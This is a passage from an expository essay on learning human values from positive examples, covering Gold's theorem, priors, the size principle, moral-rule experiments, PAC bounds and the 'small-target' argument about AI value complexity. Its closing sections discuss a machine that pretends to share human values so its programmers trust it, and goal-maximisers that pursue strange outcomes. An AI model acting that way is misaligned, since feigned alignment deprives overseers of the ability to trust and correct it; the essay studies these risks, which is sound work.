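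*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops this idea by describing a judge's belief about a clip as a list of numbers, each giving the strength of a feature she cares about. Her comparisons can reveal her values even if her beliefs are false. The ambiguity disappears if her beliefs about different clips vary enough that combinations of them cover every mixture of features that can occur. If the camera never showed any scrapes, her beliefs would never include them, and her comparisons couldn't reveal how much she minds them.

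The paper acknowledges that designers can't model these beliefs precisely and don't have a list of the features people care about. In one example, the designers know only that the judge's features have a certain symmetry, and a model that covers every reward function with that symmetry is enough. A rough model can work, but it has to be broad enough to include the truth. Comparisons alone don't show whether a model is that broad, because a judge who missed a scrape can give the same answers as one who doesn't mind scrapes.

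### Whether judging is easier than planning

One reasonable reply is that learning from comparisons between outcomes requires fewer assumptions. A learner that infers a person's values from years of her behaviour has to make assumptions about her foresight, self-control and knowledge of the options. If she instead compares two outcomes she can see, the learner only has to assume that she usually prefers the one she values more. For example, a driver who planned badly and missed her exit can still say that she would rather have arrived on time.

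This assumption is weaker, and it seems safe for a drive home. It would rule out the reversed judge while assuming much less than a full theory of human planning does. But it is still a normative assumption, because comparisons can't confirm it, and people's answers sometimes show that it isn't enough. For example, the person who joins a gym and then can't face exercising prefers exercising to going home if asked in advance, but prefers going home if asked at the gym door. Both answers compare the same two outcomes, so the designers have to decide which answer expresses her values.

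The reply also depends on the outcomes being complete. The woman who loves the island could see the queue, but the learner went wrong because her judgement included what would come afterwards. Marklund and colleagues say that longer clips make the learned reward a mixture of reward and value, but that this doesn't remove the danger. In principle, a clip could continue until everything that mattered had happened. For a decision about a career or a new technology, that could take decades, so the judge would have to rely on a summary and imagine the rest. This would take much of the foresight that the comparison was supposed to make unnecessary.

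## Which priors make values learnable

A learner can learn more from weak evidence if it already knows something about people. A learner's *prior* is what it believes before it sees any data. A prior can rule out some hypotheses, or keep them all and treat some as more likely than others.

Excluding hypotheses can remove Gold's obstacle. In the running example, where people permit either every act (E) or every act except act n (Eₙ), the cautious learner always succeeds if the designers exclude E. But if people do permit every act, no evidence can lead the learner to E, because the designers have ruled it out.

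Weighting is safer in this respect, because a rule that starts with a small probability can still become the most probable one later. But weighting alone doesn't remove the obstacle. Suppose a learner gives E a probability of 1/2, E₁ a probability of 1/4, E₂ 1/8, and so on. Seeing act 2 eliminates E₂ but doesn't change the relative weights of the other rules. E starts as the most probable rule and stays that way, so the learner always guesses E and is wrong whenever there is an exception.

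### Giving the examples probabilities

The relative weights can change only if the rules differ in how probable they make the examples. Bayes' rule then compares two rules, H₁ and H₂, in the light of the data D:

P(H₁ | D) / P(H₂ | D) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(D | H₁) / P(D | H₂)]

The first factor on the right comes from the prior. The second, the *likelihood ratio*, measures how much better H₁ predicted the data than H₂ did.

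In 1969, two years after Gold's paper, James Horning showed that a learner with a prior over probabilistic grammars can learn from correct sentences alone. These grammars specify how often each sentence should occur as well as which sentences are correct. If a sentence that should be common under a grammar never occurs, its absence is evidence against that grammar.

The same idea works in the running example. Suppose the examples are independent random draws, and the learner knows a minimum probability pₙ that a permitted act n comes up in each draw. If pₙ is 1 per cent, the chance that a permitted act n is still missing after 688 examples is less than 1 in 1,000.

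The learner can set a waiting time for each act, long enough that act n, if permitted, has at most a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of not appearing by then. An act that hasn't appeared when its waiting time ends is overdue. The learner guesses that the exception is the lowest-numbered overdue act, or guesses E if no act is overdue.

If E is true, the expected number of acts that ever become overdue is at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. So with probability 1 only finitely many acts become overdue, and each of them eventually appears, after which the learner guesses E forever. If Eₙ is true, act n becomes overdue and stays overdue, while any lower-numbered overdue acts eventually appear. The learner therefore succeeds with probability 1 whichever rule is true, even though nobody tells it that an act is forbidden.

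Kapur and Bilardi's *Language Learning from Stochastic Input* (1992) gives a general method of this kind for languages in which the learner can compute a lower limit on each string's probability. Variations of the method require less knowledge. For instance, the learner might know only that higher-numbered acts are less common. If act 8 has come up 50 times and act 7 has never appeared, act 7 is probably unacceptable.

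Without any such knowledge, randomness doesn't help. If pₙ could be anything, a permitted act might come up once in a trillion draws, so its absence from the first billion would be very little evidence that it is forbidden. Angluin distinguished between known and unknown distributions in this way in 1988. *Learning from Random Text* (Rossmanith, 1999) makes the same distinction. If the random process that produces the examples is fixed, every language that a program can list is identifiable, but a learner that has to succeed under every random process is much closer to Gold's learner.

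Labelled failures may add little when the learner has a suitable prior and the probabilities are known. For grammars and logic programs, a learner that picks the most probable hypothesis can achieve arbitrarily low expected error from positive examples alone. The upper bound on its error is within a small additive term of the bound for a learner that also sees negative examples.

### Preferring simple explanations

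Nobody knows the probability that a given person will do a given act, so a weaker assumption would be better. *‘Ideal learning’ of natural language* (Chater and Vitányi, 2007) assumes only that some computer program, fed random coin flips, generates what the learner hears. The learner doesn't know which program it is, but gives more weight to shorter ones and predicts each new item from everything it has heard so far.

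Their argument starts from a theorem that Ray Solomonoff published in 1978, which shows that such a learner's total prediction error is finite even over an endless record. Chater and Vitányi use it to limit particular kinds of mistake. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the source, and count an item as a surprise if it was at least f times more likely than the learner had predicted. For any f above e (about 2.72), the expected number of surprises is at most

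K / log₂(f/e).

If K is 10,000 and f is 100, the learner will be surprised at most about 1,900 times on average, however long it listens. A similar limit applies to predicting things that the language doesn't allow.

This is consistent with Gold's result because Chater and Vitányi changed the task. Their learner has to predict well, but it doesn't have to identify the language exactly. It also has to succeed only on typical records, while Gold's has to succeed even on records chosen to mislead it. In their example, a learner considers a grammar that allows any words in any order. If it hears ten million words that all fit a very simple grammar, it can reasonably reject the permissive one. Gold's learner can't, because the same words could be the start of a misleading presentation of the permissive language.

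Chater (2004), in *What can be learned from positive data?*, argues that if the lack of negative examples made language impossible to learn, it would also make it impossible to learn anything else from experience. Likewise, anyone who argues from Gold's theorem that a machine can't learn what people permit has to explain why the same argument doesn't rule out learning everyday habits, such as what people eat for breakfast.

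The ideal learner makes calculations that no computer can carry out, and the theorem doesn't limit how long learning may take. Chater and Vitányi's result on judging grammaticality also assumes that the learner hears only grammatical sentences.

A more serious problem for values is that the error measure weights each mistake by how often it matters for prediction. Chater and Vitányi point out that a disagreement about a sentence ten billion words long would hardly count against a learner, which seems right for language. But drivers also rarely pass a stopped school bus, so a learner could be wrong about it forever with almost no effect on its score, even though someone who cared about children would give that error more weight.

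### The size principle

Even a few examples can be strong evidence if the learner knows how they were chosen. Suppose there are 100 possible acts, 10 of which are household acts such as washing up. One rule permits only those 10, and another permits all 100. The learner sees five approved acts, all of them household acts.

If each example is a random draw from the permitted acts, with repeats allowed, any particular household act has a probability of 1/10 under the narrow rule and 1/100 under the broad one. The likelihood ratio for five such acts is

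(1/10)⁵ / (1/100)⁵ = 10⁵,

so the examples favour the narrow rule by 100,000 to 1. This is the *size principle*. If two rules both fit n randomly drawn examples, the examples favour the smaller rule by the ratio of the two sizes raised to the power n. A prior that favoured the broad rule by 1,000 to 1 would still leave the narrow one ahead by 100 to 1.

The principle is better at rejecting rules that are far too broad than at finding a single exception. Suppose one rule permits all 100 acts and another permits all except act 7. Each example that isn't act 7 multiplies the odds in favour of the exception by only 100/99, so it takes 688 examples to reach 1,000 to 1. If 100 yes-or-no facts describe each act, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible acts, and a billion examples would leave the odds almost unchanged.

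All of this depends on the examples being random draws from what people permit. If the five household acts instead came from somebody setting up a household robot, she would have shown household acts under either rule, because those were the useful ones. The five acts would then have the same probability under both rules, so the likelihood ratio would be 1.

Even a suspicion that this happened limits what the learner can conclude. Suppose it thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the teacher would show only household acts whatever the rule. The probability of seeing n household acts is then at least 0.1 × (1/10)ⁿ under the broad rule, compared with (1/10)ⁿ under the narrow rule. The likelihood ratio in favour of the narrow rule can therefore never exceed 10 to 1, and household acts after the first five add almost no evidence.

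Habit can mislead a learner even more. Suppose a driver has two roads to work and takes the same one on 20 mornings out of habit. A learner that assumed she chose at random among the roads she considers permissible would conclude, at odds of more than a million to one, that she thinks the other road is forbidden.

### How people work out the scope of a rule

People seem to use something like the size principle when they learn moral rules. *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar et al., 2016) uses it to explain how children could learn fairly narrow rules from little evidence. A rule might forbid only causing an outcome, or it might also forbid allowing it. *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (May, 2023) illustrates the difference with promises. The promises a person breaks herself are a subset of the promises anybody breaks, so a rule against breaking promises is smaller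 than a rule that requires her to minimise promise-breaking in general. If every violation a child hears about is something a person did rather than allowed, the smaller rule is more probable.

The examples here are violations, whereas the household acts shown to the other learner were approved. In both cases the principle favours the smallest set that contains the examples, so a machine that learned from approved acts would classify few acts as permitted, while one that learned from violations would classify most acts as permitted.

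In the 2016 experiments, participants inferred that a rule applied only to causing an outcome after seeing a single violation, in which somebody caused it intentionally. The size principle alone would rarely justify much confidence after one example, so the participants probably started with a prior that favoured such rules. Ayars and Nichols (2017) asked whether people could have learned this prior from other rules in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*.

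In Ayars and Nichols's first study, participants learned either three rules that forbade only causing an outcome or three that also forbade allowing it, and then everyone learned a new rule. Those who had seen the broader rules were more likely to think the new one was broad too. A second study found that three broad rules had a larger effect than one. In the third, participants first saw examples of laws that punished either intentional acts or accidents, and those who had seen the laws about accidents were more likely to think a new rule covered accidents. People can therefore form expectations about rules in general, which Ayars and Nichols call *overhypotheses*, and use them as a prior for the next rule. This is encouraging for value learning because designers might not have to write every prior themselves.

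Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, tested the size principle more directly by varying group size. They told 480 adults about an island with two invented groups, Hibbles and Glerks. About 35 per cent of each group wore an item such as a ribbon. Participants saw four members of one group wearing the item, were told each time that this was against the rule, and then judged whether the rule also applied to the other group. The experiment varied only the share of the island's population that belonged to the group in the examples.

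The middle column of the table gives the likelihood ratio for a rule that covers only that group, assuming the four examples are drawn at random from everyone who breaks the rule.

| Share of the population in the group shown | Likelihood ratio for the narrow rule | Judgements that the rule also covered the other group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 625 to 1 | 28% |
| 50% | 16 to 1 | 39% |
| 80% | 2.4 to 1 | 48% |

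The judgements move in the direction that the principle predicts, but much less than they should. At odds of 625 to 1, a learner with no initial preference would give the broad rule a probability of less than 0.2 per cent. Partington and colleagues, using their own statistical model, also found that people inferred broad rules more often than an unbiased learner would. They suggest that people may be biased towards inclusive rules. Alternatively, the participants may have doubted that the four examples were random, since even a small doubt limits how high the odds can go.

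They repeated the experiment with 120 children. Those aged seven and eight took the group's size into account, but those aged five and six tended to apply the rule to everyone regardless.

### Acts that nobody mentioned

A learner also has to decide whether to assume that acts no rule covers are permitted or forbidden. Nichols and Gaus (2018), in *Unspoken Rules*, found that participants taught prohibitions tended to treat unmentioned acts as permitted, while those taught permissions tended to treat them as forbidden.

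Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023), in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, repeated the experiment with 80 adults. Participants read about mice on a farm with red, blue, yellow and green barns and a rule book with only two rules. Half read that mice were allowed to visit the red barn and the yellow barn, and the other half read that mice must not visit them. Participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 6, how permissible it was for a mouse to visit the green barn. The average rating was 1.93 after the two permissions and 5.74 after the two prohibitions.

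These inferences make sense if the teacher knows the rules and is trying to be as informative as possible. If mice could visit all but two barns, she would save time by naming the two exceptions, whereas if they could visit only two, she would name those. With this assumption about the teacher, two examples tell the learner almost as much as a complete set of labels. In the running example, the assumption would remove Gold's obstacle, because a teacher who names no exception would be telling the learner that there isn't one.

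Stegall and colleagues also tested rules about what mice have to do. A separate group of 40 adults read that mice must visit the red and yellow barns, and rated the permissibility of entering the green barn at 4.02 on average, slightly on the permitted side. But among children aged four to six who heard similar rules, 23 out of 33 said that going into the green barn was not okay. Learners with different priors can evidently draw opposite conclusions from the same lesson. Stegall and colleagues were still collecting data from children when they reported these results.

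A machine would need to know whether it was being taught what is permitted or what is prohibited. A driving pupil who took the instructor's nods as a complete list of permitted manoeuvres would never try a new one. But a list of prohibitions can be just as misleading if the people who wrote it never imagined what a machine might do. A machine that assumed everything not on the list was permitted could do anything they had failed to think of.

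Nichols and Gaus found that people who learned one permission and one prohibition still tended to treat unmentioned acts as permitted, though less so if the act could cause harm. This seems a sensible safeguard for designers to try to copy, but the machine would have to recognise which unfamiliar acts are harmful, so it would already need a good deal of information about what people value.

### Whether people are born with a moral grammar

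In *Rational rules* (2021), Nichols combines these results into a general theory that people learn much of morality with the same statistical methods they use to learn anything else. His main opponents think people are born with a moral grammar, much as Noam Chomsky thinks they are born with a grammar for language. May names Susan Dwyer, Gilbert Harman and John Mikhail as recent defenders of this view.

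Their argument resembles the one linguists have drawn from Gold. Children make subtle moral distinctions at an early age, such as the one between intending an outcome and merely foreseeing it. Adults seldom teach these distinctions explicitly. Partington and colleagues cite an analysis of parent-child conversations in which moral rules came up rarely, usually as "no!" or "don't!". If children get so little evidence, the argument goes, the distinctions must already be in place. The assumption that unmentioned acts are permitted could be inherited in the same way.

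Nichols replies that the evidence isn't too thin for a statistical learner. The experiments give him some support, since people drew narrow conclusions from few examples and changed their expectations when the examples changed. However, most participants were adults who already knew many moral rules, so the results show that such learning is possible, not that children first acquire morality this way.

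The two sides also disagree about less than it may seem. Innate grammar would work mainly by exclusion, because a child would never consider most of the possible rules. The size principle also needs a limited list of candidates. Partington and colleagues' participants had to choose between a rule for one group and a rule for everyone, and the experiment made those two options obvious. If a statistical learner considered every possible set of acts, the smallest rule that fits would always be the list of examples it had already seen. The learner therefore has to treat "household acts" as a more natural candidate than "these five acts", and a machine might not share our sense of what is natural.

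May thinks Nichols's theory leaves out much of adult moral learning. Many common wrongs, such as unanswered emails and forgotten birthdays, are omissions, so a preference for narrow rules needs many exceptions. He also argues that American attitudes to gay people changed partly because people who loved a gay friend or relative noticed their own inconsistency, without learning it from a new set of labelled violations. A machine that had learned its rules statistically from these people's earlier reactions would have learned the attitude they later rejected.

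### Predicting behaviour without knowing values

The right kind of prior can therefore overcome Gold's obstacle, at least with high probability and for acts that come up often enough. But the learner may still not know what people value. Chater and Vitányi note that their theorem is about the learner's predictions. A learner can come to follow a rule of grammar without ever discovering the principle behind it.

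This matters less for language. A learner that predicts sentences well can also produce them, and Chater and Vitányi show that under certain conditions its contributions to a conversation eventually become indistinguishable from other people's. For many purposes, that counts as having learned the language. But a machine that was indistinguishable from human drivers would miss as many exits as they do, because it would have learned all their behaviour, including the parts they wish were different.

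Bayes' rule shows exactly where the prior stops helping. The two explanations of the diner who always picks cake over salad, that she likes cake or that she likes salad and chooses badly, predict the same meals, so each meal has a likelihood ratio of 1:

P(likes cake | meals) / P(likes salad | meals) = P(likes cake) / P(likes salad)

A learner that starts out thinking the first explanation is nine times as likely will still think so after a million meals. Another learner that starts with the opposite odds will make the same predictions about what she orders next, but the two will never agree about what she wants.

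In Horning's problem, by contrast, two learners with different priors eventually reach the same answer, provided that neither has excluded it, because the data gradually outweigh the priors. When the data cannot distinguish two hypotheses, the prior alone decides between them, so a mistaken prior is never corrected.

A general preference for simplicity can't be relied on to identify the diner's values either, because the degenerate pairs of planner and reward function are about as simple as any that fit her behaviour. A useful prior would have to make more specific assumptions about people.

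### What richer priors could supply

Most people would assume that the diner likes cake, because they know that people usually choose food they enjoy and that someone forced to eat it would probably complain. A machine that shared these normative assumptions would often reach the same conclusions.

Some of these shared assumptions concern the purpose of rules. Levine (2024) proposes that people decide whether somebody may break a rule by imagining what those affected would agree to if they could negotiate. For example, drivers would presumably agree that an ambulance may go through a red light. A learner that made the same assumption could work out exceptions nobody had shown it. But it would need to know roughly what each party wanted to imagine the negotiation, so this prior can extend knowledge of people's values but can't replace it.

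De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, starts from a similar gap in the evidence. He values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had a chance to show it. People care about countless outcomes they have never faced, including the effects of technologies that don't exist yet. He calls the task of predicting these values from the few people can show the *value generalization problem*.

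His solution is to infer some values from others. He is confident that a cousin of the French president Emmanuel Macron, whom he has never met, doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom either, because the cousin presumably wants to stay healthy. In his model, the value of an outcome o is its value for its own sake plus the difference it makes to other things that the person cares about:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

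Here r(o) is the value of o for its own sake, and the sum covers every other outcome x that o affects. Suppose Miriam thinks a vaccination would reduce her chance of catching flu from 10 to 4 per cent. If flu is worth −100 to her and avoiding it is worth 0, the vaccination has an impact of −4 − (−10) = 6. If the injection itself is worth −1, the total is 5, and she should want the vaccination even though she dislikes injections.

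The method could help a machine avoid confusing a means with an end, as it did with the ferry queue. A learner that observes only that Miriam got vaccinated might infer that she enjoys it. De Font-Reaulx's learner can also represent why she wanted the vaccine, so it would predict that she'd have no reason to get it if she became immune to flu. It can also predict that people want to avoid a catastrophe that has never happened, since nearly everything they care about depends on avoiding it.

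But the learner has to know which things Miriam values for their own sake and what she believes about their causes. A total of 5 could also come from an injection she quite enjoys and a flu that barely worries her. It would help to watch what she does when her risk of flu changes, as winter driving did for the mountain road, but only if the learner already knows how she plans. Her beliefs can also be false. De Font-Reaulx asks whether a machine should help someone smoke if she wants to only because she thinks smoking is harmless. His model can distinguish what she wants from what she would want if she knew better, but it doesn't determine which the machine should serve.

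Models trained on human text may already contain much of what these priors require. In the first stage of training, called *pretraining*, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text. The text includes people's accounts of what they wanted, what they did instead and why they regretted it. If a student in a story misses his deadline, the model can better predict what comes next if it expects him to be upset. A model that learns this has picked up something about the difference between goals and mistakes, even though nobody wrote down a theory of human planning for it.

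This suggests a way to use the results about positive examples. Text consists almost entirely of positive examples, because it records what people did write, and a good predictor of text can predict what people would write about whether an act was wrong or a choice was a mistake. Designers could use those predicted judgements as a prior when they interpret somebody's behaviour. They would need to assume only that these judgements are usually right, instead of listing every human bias.

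That list of assumptions is much shorter, but it still includes a normative one, because writing is behaviour too. Many people write to impress others or excuse themselves. A model would learn to predict the excuses along with the honest accounts, and better prediction alone wouldn't show which were which.

Text is also a poor random sample of what people permit. Newspapers report crashes but seldom uneventful journeys, and people rarely write that drinking water is acceptable. A learner that applied the size principle to what people mention would wrongly treat the lack of such statements as evidence that drinking water is not permitted. Pretraining might teach a model to allow for this, since people also write about why some things are news and others aren't, but experiments are needed to test how well it does so.

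May suggests that artificial systems could provide evidence in the dispute about innate morality. If they failed to learn moral rules under the conditions that children face, that might count against Nichols. A pretrained model's success wouldn't prove him right, because the model is trained on far more language than any child hears, much of it from adults who already have whatever moral grammar people are born with.

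People also disagree, and a good predictor of text has to predict all sides. It could continue an essay by a driver who thinks speeding on an empty road is harmless, or one by a driver who thinks it is always wrong. If asked what people think about speeding, it would give both answers, perhaps with an estimate of how common each one is. The designers would still have to decide which answer the car should act on.

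## What the analogy does for the small-target argument

The small-target argument is that human values are so complex that a learning process is unlikely to find them. It comes mainly from the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Whether Gold's theorem helps the argument depends on which of the argument's premises it could support.

### The argument and its premises

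Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) imagines a device that brings about whatever outcome its user specifies, by any means physics allows. A fire has trapped the user's mother in a building, so he tells the device to increase her distance from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If he forbids explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Each added condition still allows other bad outcomes, because he also cares about her health, her state of mind, the family dog and much else. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes the user's whole morality, and that describing this morality would take a long but finite description.

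To reach a conclusion about machine learning, the argument needs four premises:

1. Human values take a lot of information to specify.
2. Few of the goals a machine could have are close enough to human values to be acceptable.
3. A near miss can be almost as bad as a wide one.
4. Training does not favour the acceptable goals.

The LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* argues that human values are complex, so a random AI is highly unlikely to maximise them. This seems right for a random AI. If an exact specification takes 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits, coin flips would produce it about once in 10²⁴⁰⁸ attempts. But people don't choose a machine's goal at random. A comment beneath Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) compares the problem to winning a lottery: "big space, small target, poor aim". The argument depends on the aim being poor as well as the target being small.

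*Complexity of value*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, supports the claim that human values are complex with a list by the philosopher William Frankena. The list includes things people value for their own sake, such as knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure. These are hard to reduce to one another. For example, more freedom can make people happier, but a powerful machine whose only goal was happiness would produce more of it by making many brains and setting them to maximum happiness.

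Arbital also points out that hardly any 1,000-byte strings have a much shorter description, because there are far fewer short strings than long ones. Descriptions of 990 bytes or less could cover fewer than one string in 10²⁴. This argument applies to strings picked at random, but human values came from evolution and culture, so they may have more of a pattern.

A commenter on *Value is Fragile* raises a related objection using Deep Blue, the computer that beat chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The commenter says its function for scoring positions had 8,000 parts, but somebody who lost them all could build something just as good from the single aim of winning at chess. Another commenter replies that an emotional Deep Blue might have enjoyed using those parts for their own sake. Losing them would then have been a disaster, whatever its programmers wanted, and this commenter thinks human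 values are like that.

#### How bad a near miss is

In the same essay, Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has almost every human value but doesn't mind repetition. It might find one excellent experience and replay it forever. Arbital suggests that a machine with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte specification could achieve none of the value, rather than 95 per cent of it. The missing bytes might, for example, have required somebody to be conscious and experience the good life.

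*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) explains why powerful optimisation could have this effect. Suppose a machine maximises the number of human-shaped objects that look happy. Its goal doesn't mention their size or moral worth, and tiny mechanical dolls take fewer resources to make than people, so it makes as many dolls as it can. If a goal omits something people care about, a machine may push that thing to an extreme to score slightly higher on what the goal does include.

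These examples show that some small omissions are disastrous, but they don't show that most are. The AI researcher Katja Grace has pointed out that the examples involve rather specific ways of being slightly different. Leaving out consciousness is an enormous change, even if it takes only a few bytes to describe.

The size of the target also depends on what counts as a hit. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* favours the view that it is hard to achieve a "mostly-great" future, one with more than half the value of the best. But on that view, many futures that fall short would still be wonderful in absolute terms. The target could therefore be small if only mostly-great futures count, but large if any future most people would gladly accept counts.

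#### Why training might aim badly

Arbital defends the premise about training by comparing values with facts. Good reasoning about facts has a simple core, which is roughly to prefer simple hypotheses that fit the evidence. Evolution selected people who could answer questions such as where to find fruit, and their descendants discovered general relativity. Arbital doubts that values have a similar core. If they don't, a machine that learns to act well in three kinds of situation may act badly in a fourth. This is the premise that Gold's theorem might support, since the theorem concerns what a learner can get from examples.

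### Borrowing from Gold

A version of the argument that borrows from Gold would go as follows. A learner can't acquire a rich target from positive examples unless built-in structure narrows the options. Evolution gave people such structure, and they use it to learn one another's languages and values. Machines lack it, so they can't learn human values from approved acts.

The target's richness doesn't matter. Johnson found the mistaken belief that it does in a 1997 book by the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, who thought Gold had proved that nobody could discover rules as complex as those of a natural language without explicit correction.

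But Gold's obstacle depends on how the candidate rules overlap, not on how complex each one is. Even a rule that takes a trillion bits to write down is learnable if it is the only candidate. The rules in the running example are very simple, since specifying an exception among the first million acts takes only about 20 bits, yet the class is unlearnable from approved acts.

A known limit on the complexity of human values would remove Gold's obstacle. Suppose the learner knows that human values take at most a million bits to specify. The number of candidates is then huge but finite, and every finite class is learnable in the limit from positive examples. Yudkowsky himself argues that the specification is finite because the brain is not infinitely complicated. But learning in the limit has no deadline, so it could still take far too long.

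The borrowed argument is right that a learner needs some built-in structure, because no learner succeeds on every class. But Gold's theorem doesn't require this structure to be innate or to resemble ours. Designers can build some of it into a machine, and training on human text may supply more.

### What length costs

Another branch of learning theory does measure how many more examples a learner needs when the rule is more complex, and the increase is surprisingly small. In *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, the learner sees random examples and only has to be very likely to find a nearly correct rule.

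Suppose there are N candidate rules, one of which is true, and the learner sees m independent random acts, each correctly labelled as permitted or forbidden. Call a rule bad if it misclassifies more than a fraction ε of acts, weighted by how often they come up. A bad rule fits one random example with a probability below 1 − ε, so it fits all m with a probability of at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is no more than e^(−εm). There are fewer than N bad rules, so the probability that any of them fits every example is at most Ne^(−εm). To keep this below δ, it is enough that

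m ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

If specifying the rule takes a million bits, N is 2^1,000,000. For an error rate of 1 per cent and 99 per cent confidence, ε and δ are both 0.01. ln N is about 693,147 and ln(1/δ) is about 4.6, so about 69 million examples are enough. For Arbital's 1,000 bytes, about 555,000 examples are enough.

Each extra bit doubles the number of candidates, but the learner needs only about 69 more examples. For a machine with a random goal, each extra bit halves the chance of success, but a learner can use its examples to eliminate wrong candidates. The calculation also works for an infinite list of rules if the learner always chooses the shortest one that fits, because N is then only the number of rules no longer than the true one.

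The bound makes strong assumptions. The true rule must be among the candidates, every label must be correct, and the learner must find a rule that fits, even though no computer could check 2^1,000,000 candidates one by one. The examples must also include acts labeled as disapproved, because a rule that permits everything fits any number of approved acts.

Most importantly, the acts that the learner later judges must come from the same distribution as the examples. Even then, the bound limits only the average error. The 1 per cent of acts that the learner gets wrong could include every case of passing a stopped school bus. An act that comes up once in a billion draws will probably not appear among 69 million examples. A powerful machine could also create situations that were rare or absent in training, such as a world full of mechanical dolls. Rare and unfamiliar cases are therefore a more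 serious problem than the length of the specification.

### Children and grammar

Both sides can use children's success with grammar as evidence. Johnson sets out a common argument for innate knowledge of language. According to this argument, children learn their language without anybody telling them which sentences are wrong, which they could do only if something limited the languages they considered, and these limits must be innate. A supporter of the small-target argument could add that machines inherit no such limits for either grammar or morality. An opponent could reply that nearly every child learns a very intricate target from mostly positive examples, so intricacy and a lack of correction don't make learning impossible.

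Johnson shows that Gold's theorem can't settle this dispute, because "learnable" has two meanings. He calls a class of languages *identifiable* if it is learnable in Gold's sense. A class is *acquirable* if almost any normal child, in almost any normal surroundings, learns a language in it, or something close enough, between the ages of one and five. Human languages are clearly acquirable, but Gold's theorem is about identifiability, and neither property implies the other. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that children need innate limits, or that a machine without them would fail.

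The PAC bound gives a rough sense of how much a child could learn in the time available. If the 4.3 million sentences in the estimate Johnson quotes were labelled random examples, they would be enough to search a class of about 2^62,000 candidate grammars and find one with an error rate of 1 per cent. But almost none of the sentences are labelled, so the child's task is harder in that respect.

Language models weaken the claim that learning grammar requires something innate to humans. They write fluent English without it, although they train on far more text than any child hears. This, along with the experiments in which people inferred a rule's scope from a few examples, is some evidence that machines can learn moral rules too. But grammar is easier to learn than moral rules, because people constantly use the constructions that matter most and mistakes rarely hurt anyone. The moral rules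 that matter most may concern situations that hardly ever arise.

### When the information is missing

A better version of the small-target argument doesn't depend on Gold's theorem. Its claim is that the data may leave out some of the information the learner needs, however much data there is.

According to Arbital, some of the 1,000 bytes may never make an unambiguous difference to the labelled examples, and even 50 ambiguous bytes would be very bad. Fifty bytes are 400 bits, so about 10¹²⁰ different specifications would fit the data equally well. More examples of the same kind wouldn't reduce this number.

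In Soares's example of how this could happen, designers might give high ratings to real happy people and low ratings to real suffering, but never think to include mechanical dolls that imitate happiness. The machine could then learn to value anything human-shaped that claims to be happy. In principle, this is easy to fix, since the designers could label a doll as worthless or the machine could ask about one, but the machine has to know which questions matter. Soares imagines one that asks about wind patterns in its first week and differences in elevation in its second, and the programmers lose interest before it asks whether people need brains.

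Armstrong and Mindermann's no-free-lunch theorem is about information that no behaviour can reveal, such as whether the diner likes the cake she always picks. It doesn't by itself show that the target is small, because the learner in the cake example lacks only one bit. By contrast, labelled examples can identify a nearly correct rule from among 2^1,000,000 candidates.

How much this helps the small-target argument depends on how much information is missing, which nobody knows. If a few assumptions about human rationality are enough, designers may be able to write them down. If designers need a separate judgement for each of countless desires and mistakes, the missing information could be enormous, and the argument would regain much of its force.

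### Knowing values and adopting them

A machine could have all the information about human values and understand what its designers intended, but still not want to act on that knowledge. Soares compares this to contraception. People understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but this doesn't make them object to contraceptives.

In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to his 2007 essay to stress this distinction. He denies ever arguing that a superintelligent machine would find human values hard to predict. He writes that their complexity matters because it affects how much designers would have to make the machine want.

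In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) accepts that MIRI's researchers expected machines to understand human values. He is concerned with the separate task of producing a function that people can use to evaluate any outcome. A machine that understands values might not provide one, because it could lie or stay silent. But the language model GPT-4 follows directions and acts within moral constraints fairly well, and it generally answers moral questions. Barnett notes that the complexity of value was the main difficulty Yudkowsky foresaw in identifying values. He therefore thinks GPT-4 is evidence that this part of the problem is easier than MIRI's researchers had suggested.

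Barnett's argument is persuasive for familiar questions, but his critics reply that a function can agree with people about ordinary outcomes and still be unsafe for a powerful machine to maximise. If the function overrates even one strange outcome, such as a world of mechanical dolls, the machine may find that outcome and pursue it. Good answers to moral questions also don't show that a machine will act on them. GPT-4 is therefore better evidence that machines can learn a lot about human values than that people can safely build machines to pursue them.

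Making a machine adopt human values may take much less information than writing them out. Arbital defines complexity of value as a claim about a machine that has to be complete when its designers finish it, without looking at people any further. It says a machine could instead learn its values from people, and calls this a "meta" solution. Soares sketches one in which the designers mark part of the machine's model of the world as the model of its operator, and write rules for extracting the operator's preferences from it. These rules could be much shorter than a list of the preferences. But they would have to separate the operator's values from her mistakes, and nobody has worked out rules known to be safe.

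Training also can't easily distinguish a machine that shares human values from one that pretends to. Arbital warns that a machine that gives surprisingly good moral answers may have learned to say whatever makes its programmers trust it. If both machines behave identically throughout training, nobody can tell from that behaviour which one shares human values. This problem would arise even if human values were simple. If people wanted only diamonds, a machine with another goal could still pretend to want diamonds.

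### Counting goals

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope attacked a similar argument in their 2024 essay, *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. The argument is that training will probably produce a machine that only pretends to be aligned, because more goals would lead a machine to pretend than to be sincere. Belrose and Pope objected that the same reasoning would imply that neural networks can't generalise from their training data.

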